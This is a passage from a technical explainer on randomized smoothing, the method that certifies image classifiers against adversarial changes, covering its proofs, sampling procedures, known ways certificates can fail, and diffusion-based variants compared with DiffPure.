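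Let S be the region of image space where f returns A. S must contain at least a share p of the original cloud. The worst f is the one whose region S contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible.

The worst classifier's region must contain probability p from the original cloud and as little as possible from the shifted cloud. Each point in image space adds some of both, so the best strategy is to start with the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original one, and stop when the region contains p from the original. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that this strategy is optimal, as part of finding the best rule for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

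For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities at a point z is

shifted density / original density = exp( (δ·(z − x)) / σ² − ‖δ‖² / (2σ²) )

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The further z lies in that direction, the higher the ratio. The worst region takes the points with the lowest ratios first, so it starts from the side facing away from the attack and ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Everything on one side of a flat boundary is called a half-space, and we label this one H.

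To check that no other region does worse, let t be the ratio at the boundary of H. Write X(·) for the share of the original cloud inside a region and Y(·) for the share of the shifted cloud. For any other region S that holds at least p of the original cloud,

Y(S) − Y(H) = Y(S outside H) − Y(H outside S)

≥ t · [X(S outside H) − X(H outside S)]

= t · [X(S) − X(H)] ≥ 0

The middle step holds because the ratio is above t everywhere outside H and at most t everywhere inside it. The last step holds because S contains at least as much of the original cloud as H does. S therefore contains at least as much of the shifted cloud as H does, which makes H the worst case.

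What remains is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a half-space that holds exactly p of the original cloud must have its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of the shifted cloud that still lands on the A side is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius for two classes is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p). This agrees with the general formula because p_B = 1 − p_A and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

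With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the boundary lies 1.163 from x, and the worst classifier loses votes as follows:

| l2 size of the attack | Lowest possible vote for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% |
| 1.0 | 62.8% |
| 1.163 | 50.0% |
| 1.2 | 47.1% |

With more than two classes, the worst-case classifier also has a half-space for the runner-up on the far side, and the attack moves the cloud of noisy inputs towards it. A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖ reaches R.

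### The same radius from a speed limit

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof, which connects smoothing with networks like LipNeXt. Certificates for those networks come from dividing the output's margin by K, a limit on how fast the output can change.

A base classifier usually has no useful K, because its answer can jump at any point. Averaging over noise removes the jumps. Salman and colleagues first show that, for σ = 1, A's vote share changes by at most about 0.8 per unit of l2 distance. This bound alone is weak, because it certifies a radius of only about 0.63 even when the vote is unanimous.

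This proof gets the full radius by replacing the vote share p with Φ⁻¹(p), a scale that stretches out the differences between very high shares. On this scale, the vote changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the two-class case, an even vote is at 0, so the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A), and dividing it by 1/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. The half-space also appears in this proof, as the classifier whose vote share changes fastest.

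### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no perturbation larger than R can be certified without knowing more about f than p_A and p_B. For any such perturbation, there is a base classifier with exactly the same p_A and p_B, the half-space classifier from the proof, for which the perturbation defeats g.

An attack just beyond R may still fail on a real network. It will succeed against a two-class classifier whose own boundary is flat, because smoothing then changes none of the answers and R is exactly the distance from x to the boundary. Other classifiers can be far more robust than their certificates guarantee. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with a single number as input and σ = 1, in which f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input falls outside the interval 54% of the time, so g returns A with a certified radius of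 only 0.1. But B is most likely at x = 0, since moving x in either direction makes the noisy input fall outside the interval more often. So g returns A everywhere, and no perturbation of any size can change its answer.

The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds for any function, even a random one. A small certified radius may therefore reflect how little the defender knows about f rather than a real weakness in the classifier. Unlike the two DiffPure theorems, the smoothing theorem does take the classifier into account, through its vote at the particular input.

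The defender doesn't need to know whether someone has altered the input. If g has a certified radius of 1.16 at an altered image, and the original lies within 1.16 of it, then g gives both images the same label, though that label may be wrong.

### Taking the vote with a finite number of copies

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly when f is a large neural network, so it has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. This sampling causes the small probability of error. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting and another for certifying.

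PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of x and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then uses a standard test to compute the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. If that probability is at most α, it returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two classes, PREDICT returns an answer if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images using 100 copies of each, 4% using 1,000 and 1% using 10,000. g misclassified most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies anyway.

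CERTIFY needs more copies, because it has to estimate how large the majority is:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on a fresh and much larger set, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A from the count, using a method that overestimates p_A with probability at most α.
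4. If the lower bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

The two samples must be separate. The top class in a sample may lead partly by chance, so measuring its share with the same votes that selected it would tend to overestimate that share. With a fresh sample, a wrong guess in step 1 usually leads to a low count and an abstention, and the probability of a false certificate is still at most α.

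The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest value of p_A at which a count at least this high would still have a probability of more than α. If σ = 0.5 and f returns A for 99,100 of 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.99 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The same 99.1% share in a sample of only 1,000 would give a bound of about 0.978 and a radius of about 1.0.

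For simplicity, CERTIFY assumes that every vote A did not get went to a single rival, so it never estimates p_B. Cohen and colleagues found that this assumption is usually close to the truth. When it isn't, CERTIFY can certify much less than the full theorem allows. If A has 40% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the full theorem certifies a radius of about 0.51σ, but CERTIFY abstains because A has no majority.

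The usual choice of α is 0.001, so CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for any given image. Over a test set of 10,000 images, about ten false certificates could occur in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues worked out a correction for this and found that it barely changed the certified accuracy. However, the error rate describes the procedure, and a confidence interval offers no guarantee about a particular estimate after the fact, as Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

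The certificate covers the exact vote behind g, not every sample PREDICT might draw. Near the edge of the certified radius, A may have only slightly more than half of the exact vote, so PREDICT may abstain.

### Why a unanimous vote is not enough

In theory, R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. In practice the sample sets a ceiling. Suppose that f returns A for all n copies. The true p_A could still be a little below 1, because a class with probability p wins n votes in a row with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value at which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). Even with a unanimous vote, then, the radius can't exceed

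R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α = 0.001, the ceiling rises very slowly:

| Copies, all voting for A | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Using 100,000 noisy copies of the input instead of 100 takes a thousand times as many runs of the network and multiplies the largest radius that can be certified by about two and a half.

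With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of test images at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0. The drop to zero is due to the ceiling rather than a sudden weakness in the classifier, because with 100,000 copies no image can get a certificate beyond 1.91. The only practical way to certify larger changes is to use more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

No fixed rule for turning a vote count into a lower bound can beat Clopper–Pearson, but Voráček improved on it by adding a random draw. Clopper–Pearson is often more cautious than α requires, and the random draw removes the excess caution. The gain is modest, and for 100 unanimous votes and a middling draw, the ceiling on the certified radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ.

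He also avoids fixing the number of copies in advance. If the first ten of 100,000 votes already show that an image has no chance of a certificate, the rest are unnecessary. But checking after every vote and stopping when the result looks favorable would break the error guarantee, because each check is another chance to be wrong. One of his solutions checks only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and allows the k-th check an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most α, however long the voting continues.

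### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any f, but the certificate would be useless for most classifiers. A network trained only on clean photographs cannot be expected to label very noisy ones correctly. Its predictions would be spread across classes, p_A would be low, and CERTIFY would abstain or certify the wrong class. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy was close to zero.

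Cohen and colleagues therefore add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same σ that the smoothed classifier will use. They give a partial justification. Training should raise the probability that f labels x + ε correctly, or equivalently the logarithm of that probability. If the network's confidence in the correct class replaces its yes-or-no answer, the target becomes the logarithm of the average confidence over the noise. Reducing the usual training loss on noisy images raises the average of the logarithms, which is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so it raises a lower bound on the target. In their experiments, training at a different noise level reduced certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

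Other training methods help. Li and colleagues penalize the network when its output for a noisy image differs from its output for the clean one. Salman and colleagues train on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training, with examples made for the base classifier alone, did noticeably worse.

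None of this training comes with a proof or needs one, because smoothing's guarantee comes entirely from the vote. A poor training method makes certificates smaller or rarer, but it can't make them false. Earlier researchers had tried noise training as a defense without adding noise at test time, and Li and colleagues note that later work showed it to be ineffective.

Image resolution affects how much noise a network can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues consider a picture with twice as many pixels along each side. Averaging every two-by-two block restores the original size and halves the standard deviation of the noise. A network can therefore tolerate twice the noise on the larger picture and certify twice the radius with the same accuracy. But the larger picture has four times as many pixels, so if the attacker spreads the change evenly, the certified change per pixel is the same as before.

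### Other noise for other kinds of change

Gaussian noise suits l2 perturbations because the lowest possible vote for A after a shift δ depends only on the length of δ. The Neyman–Pearson argument works for any noise with a known density, but the worst region is seldom as simple as it is for Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) gives general methods for calculating the radius in such cases.

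Li and colleagues used Laplace noise for l1 changes, whose size is the sum of the absolute shifts, but uniform noise gives better results. If the noise added to each value in the image is drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, the certified l1 radius is λ(2p_A − 1). On ImageNet at an l1 radius of 2.0, Yang and colleagues certified 42% of images with uniform noise, compared with 26% for the earlier Laplace method. The survey by Anderson and colleagues lists discrete noise for attacks that alter only a few pixels, and asymmetric noise for certified regions that extend further in some directions than in others. Methods for text randomly change letters, words or tokens instead of adding numerical noise.

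In an l-infinity attack, the attacker may shift every pixel a little. Yang and colleagues proved that a certificate based only on the vote shares cannot guarantee useful accuracy against such attacks beyond a radius of roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. This holds for any choice of noise, even if the noise differs from one input to the next. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) likewise concludes that certifying an l2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is already almost the best that smoothing can do.

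## Why could attackers not break the certificates, and what can still go wrong?

An adaptive attack on a purifier tries to exploit something the designers missed, such as a usable gradient or a change that survives the denoising. Against a smoothed classifier, an attacker who stays within the certified radius has no such weakness to exploit, because the theorem holds even for the attacker's best possible change and the worst possible network. The known failures arise outside the theorem, from the software that runs the defense, the training data, or people who read more into a certificate than it guarantees.

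### What could an attack inside the radius exploit?

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the network's weights, the noise level and all the code. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, a 99% vote for A and a certified radius of 1.16, any change of l2 size 1.0 leaves A with at least 62.8% of the vote, however good the attack is. A purifier has no such guarantee, so each better attack could lower its result.

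The certificate doesn't use gradients, because CERTIFY only counts votes. Better gradients lowered DiffPure's measured robustness, although the defense hadn't changed. But a much better way to differentiate a smoothed classifier wouldn't change the votes at the original image, so the radius would stay the same.

The design can be public, but the noise must be unpredictable. The error limits that Cohen and colleagues prove for PREDICT and CERTIFY apply when the defender draws fresh noise after the image is fixed. An attacker who knew the next 100 noise patterns could tailor an image to them, and their robustness theorem wouldn't rule this out, because it concerns the exact vote over all possible noise. Carlini and colleagues accept keeping this noise secret, since the defender replaces it with every query.

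Purifiers relied more heavily on randomness, and attackers overcame it by averaging over many runs. Averaging helps much less against a smoothed classifier, because it only gives a better estimate of the exact vote, which the theorem bounds.

Purification also relied on learned networks working well on inputs an attacker had chosen, and Kassis and colleagues showed that an accurate gradient can steer the denoiser itself. An attacker may also be able to fool a smoothed classifier's base network on many individual noisy copies, but the proof already allows for the worst network consistent with the votes. The noise comes from a fixed formula that the input can't influence.

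The theorem's one condition on the base classifier f is that its answers must not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out this condition, which is easy to overlook, in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. A program that returned A for its first million calls and B afterward could receive a certificate for A and then violate it.

### Attacks just outside the radius

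Cohen and colleagues attacked their own classifier. They took ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly and certified up to some radius R, then used a gradient attack to look for a change that would alter the label. They succeeded on 17% of the pictures when they allowed changes up to 1.5R, and on 53% when they allowed up to 2R.

These successes don't contradict the certificates, which only apply up to R. They show that the attack worked, so useless gradients don't explain smoothing's good results. The 83% of pictures that the attack failed to break at 1.5R may be robust well beyond what the theorem can prove, or a better search might have broken them.

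Salman and colleagues designed a stronger attack for smoothed classifiers. It averages the network's class scores over many noisy copies of the input and follows the gradient of that average. They used the attack to train better base classifiers, which led to larger certificates, whereas better attacks on purifiers had lowered the purifiers' reported robustness.

A certificate can also help an attacker. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who searched only beyond the certified radius because no adversarial example could exist within it. This let them find adversarial examples more often than the best earlier attacks did.

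### Rounding errors can make a certificate false

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large, and that an attacker can search for failures between the true radius and the computed one.

Jin and colleagues started with linear classifiers, where the certified radius is the distance to a flat boundary. For one handwritten digit, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and they found a change with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 that altered the label. On random linear classifiers, this search succeeded about half the time, roughly as often as rounding pushed the radius up instead of down. The computed length of the change can also be wrong. When they required the true length to lie within the radius, the success rate fell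 to about 5%.

The problem also affects programs that verify neural networks from their weights. Jin and colleagues found adversarial images for 9,671 handwritten digits on a small, ordinarily trained network, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust to a change of the same size for each digit. The verifier wrongly confirmed robustness for 1,531 of them, or about 16%.

The rounding error grows with the number of calculations and the size of the values, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a reliable repair. In an extreme linear example, the error reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit certain to enclose the true value. Each step rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and the program reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's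 success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

They also reported breaking certificates from randomized smoothing, with success rates of up to 21.11% when the classifier used 100 noisy copies and up to 4.79% when it used 10,000. This result is doubtful because Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce it, and they explain how sampling luck could have produced it. For each image, the attack tried 1,000 altered versions and counted as a success if any of them got a different label in a simple majority vote.

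Suppose an altered image leaves A with 62.8% of the exact vote. A sample of 100 copies will produce a majority for the other class about 0.3% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts with fresh noise, this has a more than 90% chance of happening at least once, even if the certificate is true and there is no rounding error. Using more copies makes these wrong majorities rarer, which fits the lower success rate at 10,000 copies. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how their success rate relates to the error probability that smoothing already allows.

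### A classifier built to cheat

Rounding can still break smoothing badly if someone designs the classifier to exploit it. On a computer that keeps only two significant digits, adding noise of 0.034 to a pixel of 0.82 gives 0.854, which rounds to 0.85. No noisy copy of this pixel can have a third decimal place. If the pixel starts at 0, the same noise gives 0.034, which has three decimal places. A classifier can therefore often tell the original pixel value from the last digits.

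The trick still works with the extra digits that real computers keep. Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result has changed. Noisy copies of 210/255 always pass the check, while noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

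The proof fails here because it relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two neighbouring images, and rounding can remove nearly all of that overlap. The loss can be small for a single pixel. Voráček and Hein found that most brightness values have another value at most two steps away such that a noisy copy has just under a 99% chance of being one that either could have produced. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if half of them have a 99% chance each, the chance for the whole image is about two in ten million. We can then infer almost nothing about the votes at one image from the votes at its neighbour.

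Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups. On 1,000 test images, the standard procedure gave it 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network that handles all other images. Voráček and Hein compare this with the carmakers whose software recognized emissions tests.

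Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness step before the network sees it. The program draws the rounded values directly instead of adding noise and then rounding. It uses probabilities calculated in advance to very high precision and needs only a supply of fair coin flips. The last digits then carry no hidden information. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if the program reuses the same noise for all the test images, and 31.70 seconds if it draws fresh noise for each one.

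For ordinary networks, the repaired and standard procedures gave certified accuracies within one percentage point of each other in tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The standard certificates were therefore probably close to correct for those networks, although, as Voráček and Hein note, the absence of a counterexample doesn't prove it. Since the repair adds so little computation for images, there is little reason not to use it.

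### Tampering with the noise

The repaired procedure still needs fair coin flips, which come from a random-number generator. Dahiya and colleagues asked what an attacker could do by changing only that generator.

An attacker who controls the noise can make CERTIFY report too large a radius. Suppose the label of a one-pixel image changes if the pixel gets darker by 0.1, but never changes if it gets brighter. With normal noise and σ = 0.25, about 66% of the noisy copies keep their label, which gives the correct radius of 0.1. If the attacker makes all the noise positive, every copy is brighter and keeps its label. With 10,000 unanimous votes, CERTIFY reports a radius of about 0.80, which is eight times too large.

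Dahiya and colleagues did this to the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python numerical library. The generator produces 64 random bits at a time, one of which sets the sign of the noise. In the strongest version of the attack, they forced that bit so that the noise was always positive. They then compared certificates for CIFAR-10 images with and without the tampering, wherever the predicted label was the same. The certified radius grew by more than half for 28% of the images, and by a factor of 81 in the most extreme case. A weaker version, which changed the sign only some of the time, inflated the radius by more than half for 9% of the images.

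The standard randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, failed to catch the attacks when run at their default settings. Dahiya and colleagues call for new standards suited to machine learning. In the meantime, a defender could check the finished noise as well as the raw bits. A simple check of the average would expose the strongest version of the attack, whose noise is always positive and so averages well above zero, but subtler tampering would need better checks.

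An attacker could also shrink the radii, which would force the defender to abstain or use more computation. All of these attacks require access to the defender's software or hardware, or to a cloud service that supplies the noise. An attacker with that access is much stronger than one who can only alter an image, but Dahiya and colleagues cite a precedent in which the US National Security Agency got a weakened random-number generator into a published standard and commercial encryption software.

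### True certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can also get a wrong label certified without tampering with the certificate procedure, by moving an image far enough past the classifier's decision boundary. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) demonstrated this in *Breaking Certified Defenses* with their "Shadow Attack", which makes changes that are large in total but hard to see. They call the result a spoofed certificate.

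Such a certificate is true, because small further changes to the altered image don't change its label. The earlier certificate for the original image is also true. If the original has a certified radius R for one label and the altered image has a certified radius R′ for another, the two certified regions can't overlap, because any image in both would need two labels. The attacker must therefore have moved the image by at least R + R′.

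This change can still look very small. If R is 0.5 and R′ is 1.0, the distance must be at least 1.5, which is about one brightness step for each pixel value when spread evenly over an ImageNet picture. A real attack may need to go much further. But even l-infinity changes of four brightness steps can have an l2 size of about 6.1 on ImageNet, while the certificates of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5 stop short of 2, which leaves a lot of room for changes that are too large for the certificate to cover but too small for people to notice.

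*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) measures an attack's strength by the certified radius that CERTIFY returns for the wrong label on the altered image. A larger radius means a stronger attack. The method starts from ordinary adversarial examples and builds a region around them in which a verifier proves that the base network misclassifies every image. One such region for CIFAR-10 contained about 10^573 images. The resulting examples were significantly more effective against smoothed classifiers than the individual attacks used to build the regions.

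A large certified radius is not evidence that an image is untampered or that its label is correct. Published certified accuracy figures avoid this problem because researchers know the true labels and count only correct predictions on unaltered images, but someone using the classifier sees only a label and a radius. A larger certified radius forces an attacker to change the image more, but a proof that covers only small changes cannot rule out an attack that uses a larger one.

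### Poisoned training data

The smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier, including one that an attacker has helped to train. In *How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) made barely visible changes to training images, without changing the correct labels, so that the trained model would have small certified radii for one target class. The attack could reduce the average certified radius for that class by more than 30%. It worked even when the defender trained on noisy images or used the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues.

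The remaining certificates are still valid. CERTIFY measures the poisoned network as it is, and the results show that its votes have become less decisive. But a developer who has nothing to compare the results with may conclude that the class is simply hard to recognize. Fixing this requires something beyond the certificate, such as checking where the training images came from or comparing the model with one trained on data the developer trusts.

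### Forcing the classifier to abstain

Within the certified radius R, an attacker can't change the exact winner of the vote. But Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than R may make the vote so close that PREDICT abstains.

The table shows how often PREDICT would abstain on the earlier image, with σ = 0.5, a 99% vote for A and a certified radius of 1.16, if the base classifier were the worst one the theorem allows. The error limit is 0.001, and there are only two classes.

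| l2 size of the attack | Lowest possible vote for A | Abstains with 100 copies | Abstains with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 79.6% | less than 1% | almost never |
| 0.90 | 70.1% | 22% | almost never |
| 1.00 | 62.8% | 78% | almost never |
| 1.10 | 55.0% | 99% | almost never |
| 1.15 | 51.0% | more than 99% | 88% |

With 100 copies, an attack well inside the radius can make the classifier abstain on most runs, but it is still very unlikely to produce a wrong answer. Against an attack of size 1.0, PREDICT would return the other class less than once in ten million runs, so an attacker gains very little by submitting the same image repeatedly. DiffPure did far worse under repeated attempts.

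The defender can repair this by using more copies, as the last column shows, or by certifying a smaller radius within which A must win by a clear margin. To guarantee that A keeps at least 80% of the exact vote, the radius in this example has to shrink from 1.16 to about 0.74. With 100 copies, PREDICT would then return an answer more than 99% of the time anywhere within the smaller radius.

The harm from an abstention depends on how the classifier is used. If a person reviews the image, an abstention causes a delay. But if a vehicle has to act on the image at once, an attacker who can make the classifier abstain may be almost as dangerous as one who can make it misclassify the image. Certified accuracy doesn't measure this risk, because it describes the exact vote and not how often PREDICT will return an answer under attack.

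### Did the certificates survive because they claim so little?

A sceptic might say that the certificates survived only because they guarantee so little. For example, a guarantee that covered only changes of size zero would survive every attack without protecting anyone.

Smoothing's certificates rule out changes that do fool ordinary networks. Cohen and colleagues attacked an undefended network of the same design as the smoothed one, which gave an upper bound on the undefended network's robust accuracy. The smoothed network's certified accuracy, a lower bound on its own robust accuracy, was substantially higher.

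DiffPure provides a more direct test, because one of its claims concerned l2 changes of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a size that smoothing can certify. Kang and colleagues' attack lowered its robust accuracy from the claimed 78.58% to 64.06%. At the same size, Voráček and Hein's repaired procedure certified 60.0% of 500 test images, using a network that Salman and colleagues had first trained on ImageNet. The networks differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But DiffPure's claim, which rested on tests, failed for equally small changes, so the small size of the certified changes can't alone explain why the certificates survived.

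A correct theorem holds whether or not anyone attacks it, so its survival doesn't measure how much protection it gives. Purifiers may offer some protection against changes that no smoothing certificate covers, even after their original claims have failed. DiffPure, for example, still classified some ImageNet pictures correctly under l-infinity attacks of four brightness steps, which can be several times larger than smoothing can certify.

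A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so the prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image is perfectly robust, and CERTIFY would give every image the largest radius possible with 100,000 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are the same size, that classifier would be right 10% of the time.

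## Can a purification step be given a certificate?

A purifier can have a certificate if the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, purifies and classifies each copy, and takes a vote. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary image classifier. If the denoiser works badly, the votes split and the certificates shrink but remain valid.

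### A denoiser inside the vote

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) certified classifiers that had not been trained on noise by placing a denoiser in front of them and smoothing the combined model. At an l2 radius of 0.5, adding the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of a smoothed standard ImageNet network from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a network trained on noise.

This denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, which is easier than removing changes that an attacker chose, as the denoisers in PixelDefend and DiffPure have to do. The certificate holds even if the attacker's change survives the denoising completely, because the defender counts the votes with the denoiser in place.

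A denoiser can produce worse-looking pictures and still give better certificates. Salman and colleagues first trained denoisers to reproduce the clean image as closely as possible, then trained some of them further so that a classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The extra training left strange artifacts in the pictures but raised certified accuracy.

The method also works without access to the classifier's weights. With denoisers trained on substitute networks, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 31%, almost as high as with full access. Salman and colleagues also certified predictions from commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. To limit the expense, they used 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. With σ = 0.25 and the usual error limit of 0.001, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.37. A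 certificate for a remote service holds only while the provider leaves the model unchanged.

### One step of a diffusion model

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Their method, diffusion denoised smoothing, only had to convert the noise that smoothing uses into the kind the diffusion model expects. It needed no new theorem or training.

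A diffusion model learns from images of the form √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where t is a position in its noise schedule. Smoothing produces x + σε. Multiplying this by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σε, which has the right form if

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

The program finds the t that satisfies this equation, scales the noisy image by √α_t, and runs the denoiser. For example, α_t = 0.5 gives σ = 1. The diffusion model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range of 0 to 1, so σ and the certified radius must both be halved to convert them to the usual units. In this example, σ becomes 0.5.

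A diffusion model normally runs for many steps. At each step, it predicts the clean image, then mixes that prediction with the current noisy image and a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first prediction. The result is blurry, but ordinary classifiers recognize it more often than the sharper image from the full process. The later steps give the model no new information about the original, and the fresh noise can destroy some of what the noisy image held. The model then fills the gaps with realistic details, which may belong to a different kind of object.

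The damage seems to come from the fresh noise rather than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a many-step method that adds no fresh noise, using CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0. It raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% and a stronger classifier's from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each copy.

Even with only one step, a diffusion model beats a purpose-built denoiser, apparently because it is trained on many noise levels. In another CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

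The table shows ImageNet results for 1,000 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The undefended classifier had 88.6% accuracy. The last column gives the best earlier result from classifiers trained specially for smoothing.

| l2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Best specially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
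| 1.0 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 54.3% | about 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 23.4% |

Carlini and colleagues describe their method as better than all earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but in their own results it is slightly behind at 1.5 and 2.0. Their classifier was also trained on more images than the earlier ones, though that doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. With a classifier and a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, and the classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, their method reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method without extra data.

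### Why it falls behind at large radii

At a radius of 3.0, diffusion denoised smoothing trails the specially trained classifier by ten percentage points in certified accuracy, although it is more accurate on unaltered images (60.0% against 49.8%). It often predicts the right class, but seldom by a large enough vote margin to certify that radius.

Certifying a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1.0 requires p_A to be at least Φ(3), or 99.87%. With 10,000 copies and an error limit of 0.001, the image loses its certificate if more than three copies get a different label. Noise at this level hides much of the picture, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model sometimes fills in features of the wrong class. If this happened in even one copy out of a thousand, the image would usually miss the certificate. A radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 is much easier to certify, because p_A only has to reach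 97.7%.

The number of copies may explain part of the gap. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which would allow about 100 dissenting votes at the same radius, a share three times as large.

### What was missing from DiffPure?

DiffPure and diffusion denoised smoothing use nearly the same parts.

| | DiffPure | Diffusion denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, strong enough to mask the attack | Gaussian, with a fixed σ that enters the radius formula |
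| Denoiser | Diffusion model, many steps | Diffusion model, one step |
| Classifier | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Runs per image | Usually one | 10,000 to certify an ImageNet picture |
| Answer | The label from that run | The majority label, or an abstention |
| What is proved | Clean and attacked images become more alike as a population, and a loose bound on how far purification moves an image | No l2 change within the radius alters the exact majority, with a small stated chance of error |

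The number of denoising steps makes no difference to the proof. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image first, and everything after that can count as the base classifier f, even if it is random. The exact majority vote over DiffPure's runs therefore has a certified radius. The original version of DiffPure did not count predictions over repeated runs or take a majority vote.

The radius would be small, though. With α = 0.9, as before, the noise is about 0.17 in the usual units, and even 10,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 0.53. The l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 could reach an l2 size of 1.7, so Kassis and colleagues could defeat DiffPure's majority vote without contradicting the theorem.

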